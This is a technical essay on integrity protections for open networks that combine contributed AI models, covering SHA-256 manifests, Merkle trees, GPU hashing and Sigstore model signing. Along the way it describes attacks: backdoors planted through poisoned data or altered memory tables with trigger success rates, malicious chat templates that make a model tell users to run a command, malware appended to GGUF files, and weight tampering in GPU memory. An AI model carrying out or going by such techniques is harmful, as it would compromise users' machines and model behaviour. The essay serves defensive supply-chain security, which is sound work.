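# Hashing, signing and verified builds for open networks that combine contributed AI models

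## How open networks combine models from strangers, and what integrity means there

An open model-training network is a group of computers whose owners mostly do not know one another and that jointly produce a machine-learning model. Anyone with suitable hardware can join. Each participant trains a model, or part of one, and submits the result. Software then averages or merges these contributions into a combined model, and no central party vets them first. This spreads the cost of training over many owners, but it also lets every participant, honest or not, alter a model that everyone else will use.

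One proposal for protecting these networks adapts methods used to distribute ordinary software. Participants would hash their model files and sign the hash before the network records the contribution, and developers would build the network's software so that outsiders can check that the compiled program matches its source code. People use "integrity" for at least four different properties of a model, and these tools help with only some of them.

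### The Covenant-72B run

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets). The model is of interest because participants trained it over ordinary internet links and could join without approval. They used about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that users would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024.

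Covenant AI, the organisation behind the run, coordinated it on Bittensor, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and extend by agreement, so that no single computer can secretly change an old entry. Bittensor consists of numbered subnets, each with its own task and payments, and Covenant used Subnet 3. The ledger served as the registry, the shared record of who takes part and where to find their work. The two main roles on a subnet are miner and validator. Miners do the work, in this case training. Validators fetch the miners' submissions, score them (here mainly by how much they lower the model's prediction error) and post the scores to the chain, which pays the miners in tokens accordingly. Validators must also put up their own tokens as a stake, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work.

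The scoring system, Gauntlet, dates from an earlier, smaller run described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025). In that run, the validator with the largest stake supplied both the list of accepted miners and the saved copies of the model from which latecomers started, so the network relied on one central participant even though joining required no permission.

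In each round of Covenant-72B's training, every miner began with the same weights and trained for about 20 minutes on its own share of the text, using at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. It then subtracted its new weights from the old ones. The difference, called an update, was the miner's contribution. To shrink the update, the miner cut it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded those to two bits each. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that a miner can store the part of an update it did not send and add it to later ones.

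Each surviving value takes 2 bits and its position takes 12, so an update is about 2 gigabytes, compared with nearly 290 for the full set of differences at 32-bit precision. That is still far too much data for a blockchain, with about two dozen updates arriving every 21 minutes or so. The miners therefore wrote their updates to storage buckets, which are rented folders at a cloud provider (Cloudflare, in this run), and shared the location and read credentials with the network. The validator picked the best-scoring updates, and all the miners downloaded those files directly from the buckets and applied them. The exchange took about 70 seconds a round.

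So the shared record pointed to the updates without containing them, and a pointer stays the same when the file behind it changes. Gauntlet ignores any file that arrives outside a short window at the end of the round. The storage provider's timestamp, compared with the chain's clock, therefore rules out a late swap, but the miners have to trust the provider for that timestamp.

### The averaging rule

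On average 24.4 miners submitted an update in each round and 16.9 of them got into the model, with a ceiling of 20. The rule for combining them is short:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · (1/R) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δᴿ)

Here θₜ denotes the shared weights at the start of round t, R the number of accepted contributors, and each Δ one contributor's compressed update. The factor α sets the step size; it was 1 for most of the run and 0.65 near the end. With 20 contributors and α at 1, each contributor moves every weight by a twentieth of the change in its update. Before averaging, the software also scales the updates relative to their median size, which prevents any contributor from dominating a round by sending enormous numbers but does not change the direction of its update.

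At the reported batch size, the run comes to roughly 90,000 accepted updates. Nobody submitted the final file. Every weight in it combines the work of many strangers over thousands of rounds, so a miner's signature on one update does not apply to the combined file.

### Averaging, merging, or picking a winner

Subnet 3 no longer works this way. Covenant AI, which ran it, left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Samuel Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre", as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'*. He accused Jacob Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of keeping effective control of Bittensor and suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. Within four days Steeves had rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic, according to *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) from TAO Daily, a site that firmly supports him. Dare still held the subnet's owner key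 at the time. Steeves said he dropped the old mechanism, which he says he wrote himself, because it forced all miners to use the same hardware.

Teutonic selects a single best model instead of averaging contributions. Miners take the current best model, the "king", train it further by whatever method they like, and submit a complete model as a challenger. The challenger replaces the king only if it predicts the same test text better by a statistically solid margin. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026 the subnet held 2,163 of these contests, and 203 produced a new king, according to the model card of the winner, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The card credits a technical report to Steeves and three colleagues, so the subnet was theirs as of August 2026. They also had a larger run in mind. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of a model card on a third-party account, describes an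 untrained starting model of about 110 billion parameters for the same subnet.

Subnet 9 moved in the opposite direction, from competition to joint training. In 2024 its miners competed with complete models and the winner took all the rewards, which encouraged miners to hoard good models. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, in which a central orchestrator assigns each miner some layers of one large model. Miners with the same layers periodically average their weights. Two miners compute each slice of the average, so a false result shows up as a disagreement between them. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes an early run of this design on a 100-billion-parameter model, using single chips scattered around the world.

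Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) sorts such projects into model competitions and joint training. In a third design, participants finish training separately, and someone then combines the results by averaging the models' full weights or by merging adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model, into a model.

When a network picks a winner instead of averaging submissions, the winning file is byte for byte the one a miner submitted, so a hash taken at submission still matches it. But a bad submission that wins becomes the whole model, whereas under averaging it would have made up a twentieth of one step. The next challenger then trains from that model and may inherit its flaws.

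### Hashes, signatures and Sybil attacks

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If one byte of the file changes, the new digest bears no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given digest. Hippius' *5EqFhcKx-challenger-fk-v2*, the storage page of one Teutonic challenger, lists seven files totalling 7.5 gigabytes, with a digest for each file and a single SHA-256 digest for the package. A list of files with their digests is called a manifest. Software can hash the manifest too, so a single 64-character digest is enough to identify the exact contents of every file on it, and it fits easily on a blockchain. Anyone who downloads the files later can recompute the digest and compare it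 with the reference digest. This check is useful only if the reference digest comes from a place the attacker cannot edit, because an attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and the digest printed beside it.

A signature ties a digest to a key. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Software computes the signature from the private key and the digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. Blockchain users already have such a pair, because a blockchain account is essentially a key pair. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key vouched for exactly these bytes, but not that this person made them. The Gauntlet paper by Lidin and colleagues lists copying among the attacks Gauntlet had to handle, in which a miner takes another miner's update from the open bucket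 and posts it as its own before the round closes. Even if the network required signatures, the copier's signature would be valid.

Keys also cost nothing to make, which allows a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Under the averaging rule, an attacker with five of the twenty places controls a quarter of each round's change to the model. An attacker who wants money can register several times and send in the same update under each name. Signatures don't prevent this, since each false identity signs correctly with its own key. Gauntlet's designers relied on incentives instead. They made payment rise with the square of a miner's normalised score, so that ten chips behind one strong update earn more than ten weak entries, and they gave each miner its own data to train on. Nobody can say how many people trained Covenant-72B. The 2026 report counts at least 70 identities and treats that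 as a minimum, because identities on Bittensor can change owners, but the number of people could be lower if one owner held several identities.

### The path of a contribution

Details vary between networks, but under the proposed protections a contribution passes through nine steps between the participant's machine and the user, each of which gives an attacker an opportunity.

| Step | What happens | One way to attack it |
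|---|---|---|
| Train | A participant computes an update, adapter or full model | Train on poisoned data, so that the result carries a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers) |
| Package | The participant writes weights, settings and sometimes code to files | Include code that runs when somebody loads the model |
| Hash and sign | The participant computes digests and signs the manifest | Steal the private key and sign in the victim's name |
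| Register | The participant enters the digest and the files' location in the registry | Register under many identities |
| Fetch | Validators and miners download the files | Swap the files, or send different files to different people |
| Score | Validators test the contribution | Do well on the test and cause harm outside it |
| Combine | Software averages, merges or selects | Send an oversized update that swamps the others |
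| Convert | Someone changes the file format or quantizes the model (stores its weights at lower precision) | Slip a change into the converted file |
| Serve | An operator runs the model for users | Run a different model from the one advertised |

Some of these are close to everyday practice. Teutonic-I loads only with custom code from its own repository, so its users already run whatever that code contains. At the serving step, it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). All nine steps also depend on software that people build and distribute, and a fake client program can steal a participant's keys before any model file exists.

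### Four meanings of integrity

In the narrowest sense, integrity means that the file a validator or user holds is identical, byte for byte, to the one the participant registered. Hashes and manifests handle this almost completely, as long as the registry prevents attackers from changing the reference digest.

A signature identifies the key used to sign a model, but that key may not belong to the model's author, because someone else can copy the model and sign the copy. A transparency log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly delete from, lets a key's owner notice signatures that a thief has made with it. On an open network, often nothing connects a key to a person or company.

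An artifact has true provenance if the stated process, applied to the stated inputs, really produced it. Allen and colleagues call the matching property of a running program computational integrity. Several tools are meant to support these properties. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what someone made a file. A verified build lets outsiders link a program to its source code. Re-derivation means recomputing a file from its declared inputs and comparing digests. A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement of which program ran. These tools suit software and file conversion better than training, which takes a lot of computation to repeat and seldom gives the same bytes on different machines. Quinque and colleagues have IOTA's validators rerun part of a miner's training, but accept a result that is similar enough.

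Users of a model care most about whether it behaves acceptably, which no hash, signature or verified build can establish. Testing, including the validators' scores, bears on this, as do combination rules that limit outliers. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) note that a ledger nobody can alter helps auditors but cannot by itself prevent poisoning.

A contribution can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a miner follows the prescribed training exactly, but on text that somebody else has poisoned. The update's bytes are unchanged, its signature is valid and its provenance is true, but it contains a backdoor. By contrast, the model card for the winner of the Teutonic contest gives a good deal of evidence about the model's behaviour, at least as measured by test scores, but doesn't establish what data and methods the miners used to produce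 it.

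## Hashing model weights: what a digest covers and what it costs

Matching digests indicate that two files are byte-for-byte identical because it is hard to find two different files with the same digest. Cryptographers distinguish two versions of this property, depending on who chooses the files. The distinction matters on an open network because the participant who submits a model may be the attacker.

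*Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, defines second-preimage resistance to mean that, given one input, it is computationally infeasible to find another with the same hash value. This protects honest participants because an attacker who breaks into a miner's storage bucket cannot feasibly replace a registered update with a different file that has the same digest.

Collision resistance is a stronger requirement, because the attacker may choose both files. Without it, a dishonest miner could prepare a harmless model and a backdoored one with the same digest, register that digest, then send the harmless file to the validators and the backdoored one to users. Being able to choose both files makes the search much easier, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried. Finding a collision for an n-bit digest therefore takes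 only about 2^(n/2) attempts.

NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of security against collisions. Its strength against second preimages is 256 − log₂(L/512) bits, where L is the length of the file in bits, so longer files get slightly less protection. A 7.5-gigabyte model contains about 117 million blocks of 512 bits and loses 27 bits, which leaves 229. Neither attack is close to feasible. But a network that cut its digests to 128 bits to save space on the chain would have only 64 bits of security against collisions, which a well-funded attacker could break. Older functions are weaker. An ordinary PC can find MD5 collisions in seconds, and NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

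On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the National Security Agency's accompanying advice concerned encryption. Still, a registry should store the name of the hash function beside every digest, so that participants know which entries to redo if a function fails.

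### From a folder of shards to one digest

Developers usually split a large model into several files, called shards, and put them in a folder with some smaller files. Reducing the folder to one digest takes four steps:

1. A program reads each file from start to end and computes its SHA-256 digest.
2. It writes one line per file, with the file's path inside the folder, its size in bytes and its digest.
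3. It sorts the lines by path under a fixed rule, because different computers list the same folder in different orders.
4. It saves the sorted list, the manifest, in a fixed encoding and hashes that.

The network registers the manifest's digest. A validator who later downloads the folder first hashes the manifest and compares the result with the registry, then hashes each file and compares the result with that file's line in the manifest. A mismatch in a file's hash shows which shard changed. The validator should reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, since loading programs often find files by name and could load an extra one unnoticed.

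The last step needs a fixed encoding because two programs could otherwise write the same list with different spacing and get different digests. *Model Weight Registry*, a blog post on recording models on a blockchain, notes that software has to put JSON (a common text format for such lists) into a standard form before hashing it. Signature formats for models wrap a manifest of this kind.

### The Merkle tree

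A Merkle tree replaces the flat list with digests combined in pairs. For a model with four shards, with H as the hash function and ‖ meaning "joined end to end":

h₁ = H(shard 1), h₂ = H(shard 2), h₃ = H(shard 3), h₄ = H(shard 4)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The network registers the root. Suppose a miner has only shard 3 and wants to check that it belongs to the registered model. Somebody sends the miner a proof consisting of two digests, h₄ and h₁₂. The miner hashes the shard to get h₃, joins h₃ with h₄ and hashes the pair to get h₃₄, then joins h₁₂ with h₃₄ and hashes again. If the result equals the registered root, the shard is genuine. The miner doesn't need to trust whoever sent the proof, because a false shard would pass only if the sender had found a hash collision. In a network such as IOTA, where each miner holds a few layers of one model, miners could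 check their own layers this way without downloading the rest.

The proof grows by only one digest each time the number of pieces doubles, so a tree over 1,000 pieces needs a proof of ten digests. Designers have to settle some details in advance, such as how to handle an odd number of pieces and how to mark file digests so that nobody can pass off a pair of inner digests as a file.

For a few dozen shards, a manifest does the same job as a hash tree and is simpler. A tree is worth the extra complexity when the pieces are small. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that hashes models on graphics chips (GPUs) in blocks of 8,192 bytes. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, takes up 8.6 gigabytes, or roughly a million blocks. A flat list of their digests would exceed 30 megabytes, whereas the proof for any one block is 21 digests, or less than 700 bytes.

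### One model, many digests

The same model can be stored as many different sequences of bytes, each with its own digest. The bytes change if somebody saves the model in another file format, divides it into eight shards instead of four, stores the layers in a different order or adds a date to the metadata. Converting 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones changes the bytes of every weight but not its value, while quantization changes the values too. *Model Weight Registry* therefore recommends recording the file's format, size and exact revision along with the digest, because a name such as "latest" can later point to a different file.

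The alternative is to hash the tensors in a canonical form. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weight matrix of one layer. The program loads the model, sorts the tensors by name, and for each one hashes the name, the shape, the number type and the values in a fixed byte order. Splitting the model into different files or moving it to another file format then leaves the digest unchanged.

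A tensor digest has two drawbacks. Participants must parse a stranger's file before they can check it, which exposes them to any flaw in the parser. The digest also covers only the tensors, and a model file can contain much more.

The digest also depends on the details of the canonical form. Sentry's published algorithms hash the bytes of the tensors without their names or shapes, in the order in which PyTorch, the software framework, lists the layers. A matching digest therefore shows that the right numbers are present, but the user relies on the loading code to put each one in its place. Sentry also offers three ways of dividing a model into blocks. One joins all the tensors together and another starts a new block at every tensor, so the same model generally gets a different digest from each. A network would have to fix the layout and block size in its rules. Gan and Ghodsi did get identical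 digests across four types of Nvidia GPU.

For an open network, I expect whole-file digests to be the safer default for downloads, with a tensor digest as a second entry for comparing copies.

### What has to be inside the hash

Weights can't be used without the files that describe how to run them. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and numbers them, so rearranging its vocabulary gives the model different words from the ones the user typed. The configuration file sets the model's dimensions and can also name the code that loads the model.

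An attack in November 2026 used custom loading code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which relays research by the security company JFrog, describes a fake Llama model uploaded to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The model's configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's code. If a user had allowed code from the repository to run, that code started before the loader read any weights. A later upload from the same account contained no weights. Teutonic-I also needs custom code to load, so a digest of its weights alone would leave its users open to the same attack.

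The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. It can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can spot them, but that people don't yet treat templates as security-relevant code. In January 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantized models with about 2,600 distinct templates among them, so reviewing every template would be manageable. An earlier report, Pillar Security's *LLM backdoors at the inference level*, found that an attacker can make the repository page display a clean template while the download contains another, so only a digest of the downloaded file can establish which template a user has.

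Some newer models add a large table of learned values that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by changing only this memory component. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they altered 0.019 percent of the parameters. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded on 47.8 and 64.0 percent of the harmful requests in two standard test sets, compared with 0.9 percent and zero without it. Qwen stores these parameters in its ordinary shards, so a digest of every shard would reveal the change. If developers distribute the table separately, as other designs allow, an attacker could replace it without changing the main files. A manifest therefore has to list every component, including those that a server loads from elsewhere.

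### The malicious GGUF files of November 2026

GGUF is a common format for sharing models that people run on their own computers. A GGUF file contains a header, metadata (including the chat template), a table of tensors and the weights, in that order. The usual programs read only the byte ranges that the header specifies, so anyone can append data after the last tensor without affecting how the model runs.

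*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them, found in a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The title's victim count is too high because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected.

Two of the five came from one account and had a Windows program for remote control and password theft appended after the last tensor. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the account uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with a harmless template. On 26 November it replaced the template with one that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. Loading the model did not start the hidden program. A user had to copy and run the command, which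 would extract the program from the model file and start it.

Suppose a network had registered the digest of one of these files on the day it was uploaded. The template is part of the file, so the version of 26 November has a different digest, and any client that checks would refuse it. But the hidden program was in the file from the first day, so the registered digest covers it, and the original file would pass every later check. Users would be in the same position as the people who downloaded early. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that those people have the program on their disks without the trigger.

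| What the network registered | Hidden program after the last tensor | Template update of 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file digest, taken at upload | Preserved | Blocked |
| Whole-file digest, taken after the update | Preserved | Preserved |
| Digest of the tensors only | Outside the digest | Outside the digest |

The tensor digest is the weakest of the three here, because it would have matched on every date. Its one use here is to check a cleaned file. Düzgün published a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged. The cleaned file is safer than the registered one but fails a whole-file check. A tensor digest would confirm that the cleaning had not altered the weights.

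Unlike hashing, a stricter file format would have stopped the hidden program. The loader for safetensors, another common format, rejects any file whose tensors do not fill it exactly. This check does not protect the template, which safetensors models keep in a separate file, so an attacker could still replace the template unless the manifest includes that file.

Digests also helped to trace the malware. KIberblick looked up the manifest of a model on Ollama, a different download site, and found that the model file's SHA-256 value matched one from Düzgün's analysis. It could identify the copy without downloading it. The copy was still available on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

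### How long hashing takes

SHA-256 and similar functions process a file in order, combining each block with the result from the previous one, so the work of hashing a single file cannot be split among many processors. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests, hashing the 8.6 gigabytes of GPT2-XL on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the function.

That is about a third of a gigabyte per second at worst. At this rate, one of Covenant-72B's 2-gigabyte updates would take about six seconds to hash, and a validator could hash two dozen at once on separate processor cores. This is a small fraction of a round, which lasts over 20 minutes. The full model, at 16 bits per weight, comes to about 144 gigabytes and would take over seven minutes as a single file. Splitting it into shards would shorten this, since separate cores could hash them at the same time.

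Sentry speeds this up by hashing on the GPU, after the model has been loaded there. Thousands of threads each hash one 8,192-byte block, and a second program combines the results in a Merkle tree. The best of the three layouts reads each tensor in place in memory. For GPT2-XL, it needed 54 megabytes of extra space, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for the layout that first joins the tensors together.

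On an Nvidia RTX A6000, hashing with this layout was between 11 and 269 times as fast as on the CPU. The highest figure comes from SHA3, a newer function that is slow on CPUs. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and its gain was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across all layouts and models. An A100, a data-centre chip, reached 52 times the CPU's speed on GPT2-XL. Signing the result added about 9 milliseconds. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion parameters, and open networks now train much larger models, which these measurements don't cover. The root of a Merkle tree differs from the SHA-256 digest of the file, so users can't compare it with an ordinary published checksum.

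*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), from Intel Labs, proposes a similar design. Its programs compute SHA-256 and SHA-384 on Intel GPUs and build a Merkle tree over the parts of a model. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the software hashes it in chunks and keeps only the digest of each. When someone fine-tunes a few layers, the software recomputes only the branches above them.

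Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. They also give a target of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would be possible only for data already in the GPU's memory, which a top GPU reads at about 3 terabytes per second, or a third of a millisecond per gigabyte. By their figures, the connection from the computer's main memory carries 32 gigabytes per second, so hashing a 100-gigabyte model from there takes at least three seconds.

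### Hashes that add up

Sentry also offers a homomorphic hash, a kind in which digests can be added and subtracted. It hashes every block to a row of 16-bit numbers and adds the rows position by position, discarding any carry:

D = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod 2¹⁶

If block M₂ changes, the program subtracts the old h(M₂) and adds the new one without rehashing the other blocks. Gan and Ghodsi use this method mainly for datasets, where a running total for each provider stays correct even though training software shuffles examples from several providers. For models, their implementation ran 5 to 500 times as fast as a CPU version of the same hash.

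The sum of the block hashes is the same in any order, so each block's hash must include its position. Otherwise, an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the digest. Gan and Ghodsi's text describes including the block's index, but their printed algorithm for the layer-by-layer version includes only the layer's number, which would let an attacker swap blocks within a layer.

Unlike SHA-256, the scheme also depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, as well as on a sound function h. An attacker must not be able to find a set of blocks whose rows add up to a chosen total. Finding such a set is easier than finding a collision in an ordinary hash of equal length, because the attacker can combine many blocks at once, so the digest has to be longer. Sentry's digest is 64 bytes, and Gan and Ghodsi state no security level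 for it. I wouldn't register contributions under it without a stated security level.

Adding these digests gives the digest of a combined set of blocks, but not the digest of summed weights. A network that averages updates therefore cannot compute the averaged model's digest from the digests of the contributions, though the name may suggest that it can. Spoczynski and Melara mention homomorphic techniques only as future work, for checking encrypted models.

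### Between the check and the use

A digest describes a file at the moment it is hashed. An attacker with access to the machine can alter the model after that, but before it is used, in what security engineers call the gap between time of check and time of use.

Spoczynski and Melara's sample loader hashes the model file, then opens it again to load it, so anyone who can replace the file between the two reads can defeat the check. A safer loader would hash the same in-memory copy that it then uses. Even then, the weights usually move from the CPU's memory to the GPU after the check. Sentry avoids this by hashing them after they reach the GPU, but its threat model covers only tampering before that point.

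Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated an attack on weights already loaded into GPU memory. They work for Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring, and they tested the attack in a lab on a small model of their own. A malicious software library, imported along with the normal ones, changed a weight matrix as the model prepared to answer. The model then gave an answer with a fundamentally different meaning to the same question. The file on disk stayed the same, so hashing it again would not have revealed the change.

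One response is to keep checking the weights while the model is in use. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system for models on personal devices in which a timer inside a trusted execution environment regularly triggers a check of a few selected layers. Checking only a few layers reduces the overhead, but an altered layer can stay in use until a check includes it. *SILK* (2026) checks data as it streams from memory during each computation. The design uses message authentication codes, short check values that depend on a secret key, and stores check bits in the least significant bits of the weights. It requires changes to the chip's data paths, so miners could not just install it on their existing GPUs.

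On an open network, the person who controls a machine may want to change the weights. Validators can protect themselves by hashing a contribution on their own computers, but a user who sends questions to a stranger's server can't rely on the server's report that its check passed. Spoczynski and Melara want to run both the check and the model inside one trusted execution environment that covers the CPU and GPU, so that users could verify the report. They say this depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that was not yet available when they wrote in October 2025.

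## Signing a model: formats, identities and public logs

A digest does not show who vouches for a model, so the proposed protections add a signature. The main format made for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed within the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software on 4 April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) published the format itself that June.

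OMS puts the signature in a small separate file and leaves the model's files unchanged. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), rejects embedding signatures in the model files because developers would have to adapt an ever-growing number of model formats.

### One signature, layer by layer

Suppose a miner wants to sign a folder that contains a finished model. The software builds the signature file from the inside out:

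1. It hashes every file and lists the paths and digests in a manifest. It also computes one root digest for the whole model.
2. It writes the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about software. Each statement has a subject (the thing described) and a predicate (the description). Here the subject is the root digest, and the predicate holds the list of files and the hashing method.
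3. It signs the statement and puts both in a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
4. It wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

The signature in the third step covers slightly more than the statement:

signature = Sign(private key, encode(type, statement))

The encoding joins the statement to a label for its type and records the length of each. Without the label, an attacker might be able to present the signed bytes as another kind of document.

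### What a verifier checks

Sigstore is a free public service for signing software, and OMS uses it by default. A full check of a Sigstore signature has these parts:

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| The bundle is readable | The file is damaged or in an unsupported version |
| A trusted issuer signed the certificate | Nobody the verifier trusts has confirmed the signer's identity |
| The certificate names the expected person and login provider | Somebody else signed, or the verifier expected the wrong name |
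| The public log contains the signature, with a time when the certificate was valid | The signer bypassed the log or signed too late |
| The signature matches the statement | Somebody changed the statement, or a different key signed it |
| The files match the manifest | A file is missing, altered or extra |
| The root digest matches | The statement contradicts itself, probably because of faulty software |

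When a model is signed with an ordinary key, the verifier supplies the public key and skips the certificate and log checks. The verifier hashes the model late in the process, so a validator can reject a signature from the wrong person without reading gigabytes of weights.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates a failed verification. The tester signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted the model's configuration file, and the software reported a "signature mismatch". The signature was still valid, but the folder no longer matched the manifest. Version 1.1.0 of the software gives more detailed errors.

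That release also added an option to ignore files that the manifest does not list, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. Signers can also exclude files from the signature. The bundle records these exclusions, and the verifying software can skip the same files automatically. This is convenient for a README file, but on an open network the signer may be the attacker. A dishonest miner could exclude the chat template and replace it later, so validators should set their own list of permitted exclusions. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when developers sign only some of the files, such as the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents this attack.

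The checking software can also fail. Before version 1.0.1, the command-line tool could report success and return a success exit code even when verification had failed. An automated validator that relied on that exit code would have accepted a tampered model.

### Keys, certificates and logins

The simplest way to sign is with a key pair that the signer keeps for years. The verifier needs a reliable copy of the public key, and a thief who copies the private key can sign anything until people stop accepting that key. The signer can reduce this risk by keeping the private key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing it.

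A certificate links a public key to a name, and a certificate authority signs that link. Verifiers can then trust one authority instead of collecting every signer's key. NVIDIA signs its models this way, and its *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the certificate from NGC, the company's model catalogue, which also supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three, though users who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk from a compromised distributor therefore holds only if users get the certificate from another source.

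Sigstore lets signers log in to an account instead of keeping a long-lived key. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the provider issues a token that confirms the account. The signing software then creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate linking the new public key to the account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Automated systems can use an identity from a service such as GitHub Actions instead of a person's account.

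Signing with short-lived certificates leaves no old private key to steal, although an attacker can still take over the signer's account. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malware while the company was building its software, and the company's normal process then signed it. Short-lived certificates would not have helped, because the process would have used one to sign the malware. CoSAI nevertheless cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys.

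### What the public log adds

Sigstore records each signature and its certificate in a transparency log called Rekor. The log is a Merkle tree whose leaves are signing events, and the operator signs the root. The signature bundle includes a proof that connects the signature's log entry to the root. Anyone who kept an old root can also request proof that the current tree still contains every entry from the old one.

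Short-lived certificates have usually expired by the time anyone downloads the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that verification still works because the time recorded in the log shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

The log also makes misuse visible. Suppose a thief takes over a developer's GitHub account and signs a backdoored model. Every check in the table succeeds, but the log now has a public entry under the developer's name. A developer who watches the log can see the entry and warn users, but it doesn't help if nobody is watching. Monitoring may also show a company that a rogue insider has released a model under its name, but only after the release. *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore claims too much when it says that monitoring with the log stops insiders from doing this. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to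 monitor the log for their own identities and mentions a monitoring tool still in development.

Even careful monitoring of the log shows only that somebody signed a file, not that all users received the same one. A dishonest developer could sign two versions of a model, log both and send them to different people. A corrupt log operator could show one version of the log to users and another to the developer's monitor. The users and the monitor would discover this only by comparing the root hashes they were given.

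Logging every update would also be awkward on a network like the one that trained Covenant-72B, where miners submitted roughly 130,000 updates during the run. Each update would need a login token and a new certificate, and the log would permanently publish the miner's account, often an email address, which isn't practical for miners who want to stay anonymous.

### Who signs models in late 2026

NVIDIA began signing all its published models in NGC in March 2025, shortly before version 1.0 came out. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures, and its catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore with its own login provider, but still labels the feature experimental. Red Hat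 offers its version of the signing tool as a technology preview, and PyPI (2026) lists an April 2026 update.

CoSAI defines three maturity levels for model signing. At the first, a signature protects the model's files and identifies the signer. At the second, signatures also connect a model to the models it came from. At the third, signed statements describe how developers made and tested the model, and organisations use these statements to decide automatically which models may run. The signatures NVIDIA describes are at the first level. An averaged model would have trouble reaching the second level, since a full chain for Covenant-72B would need to include about 90,000 accepted updates.

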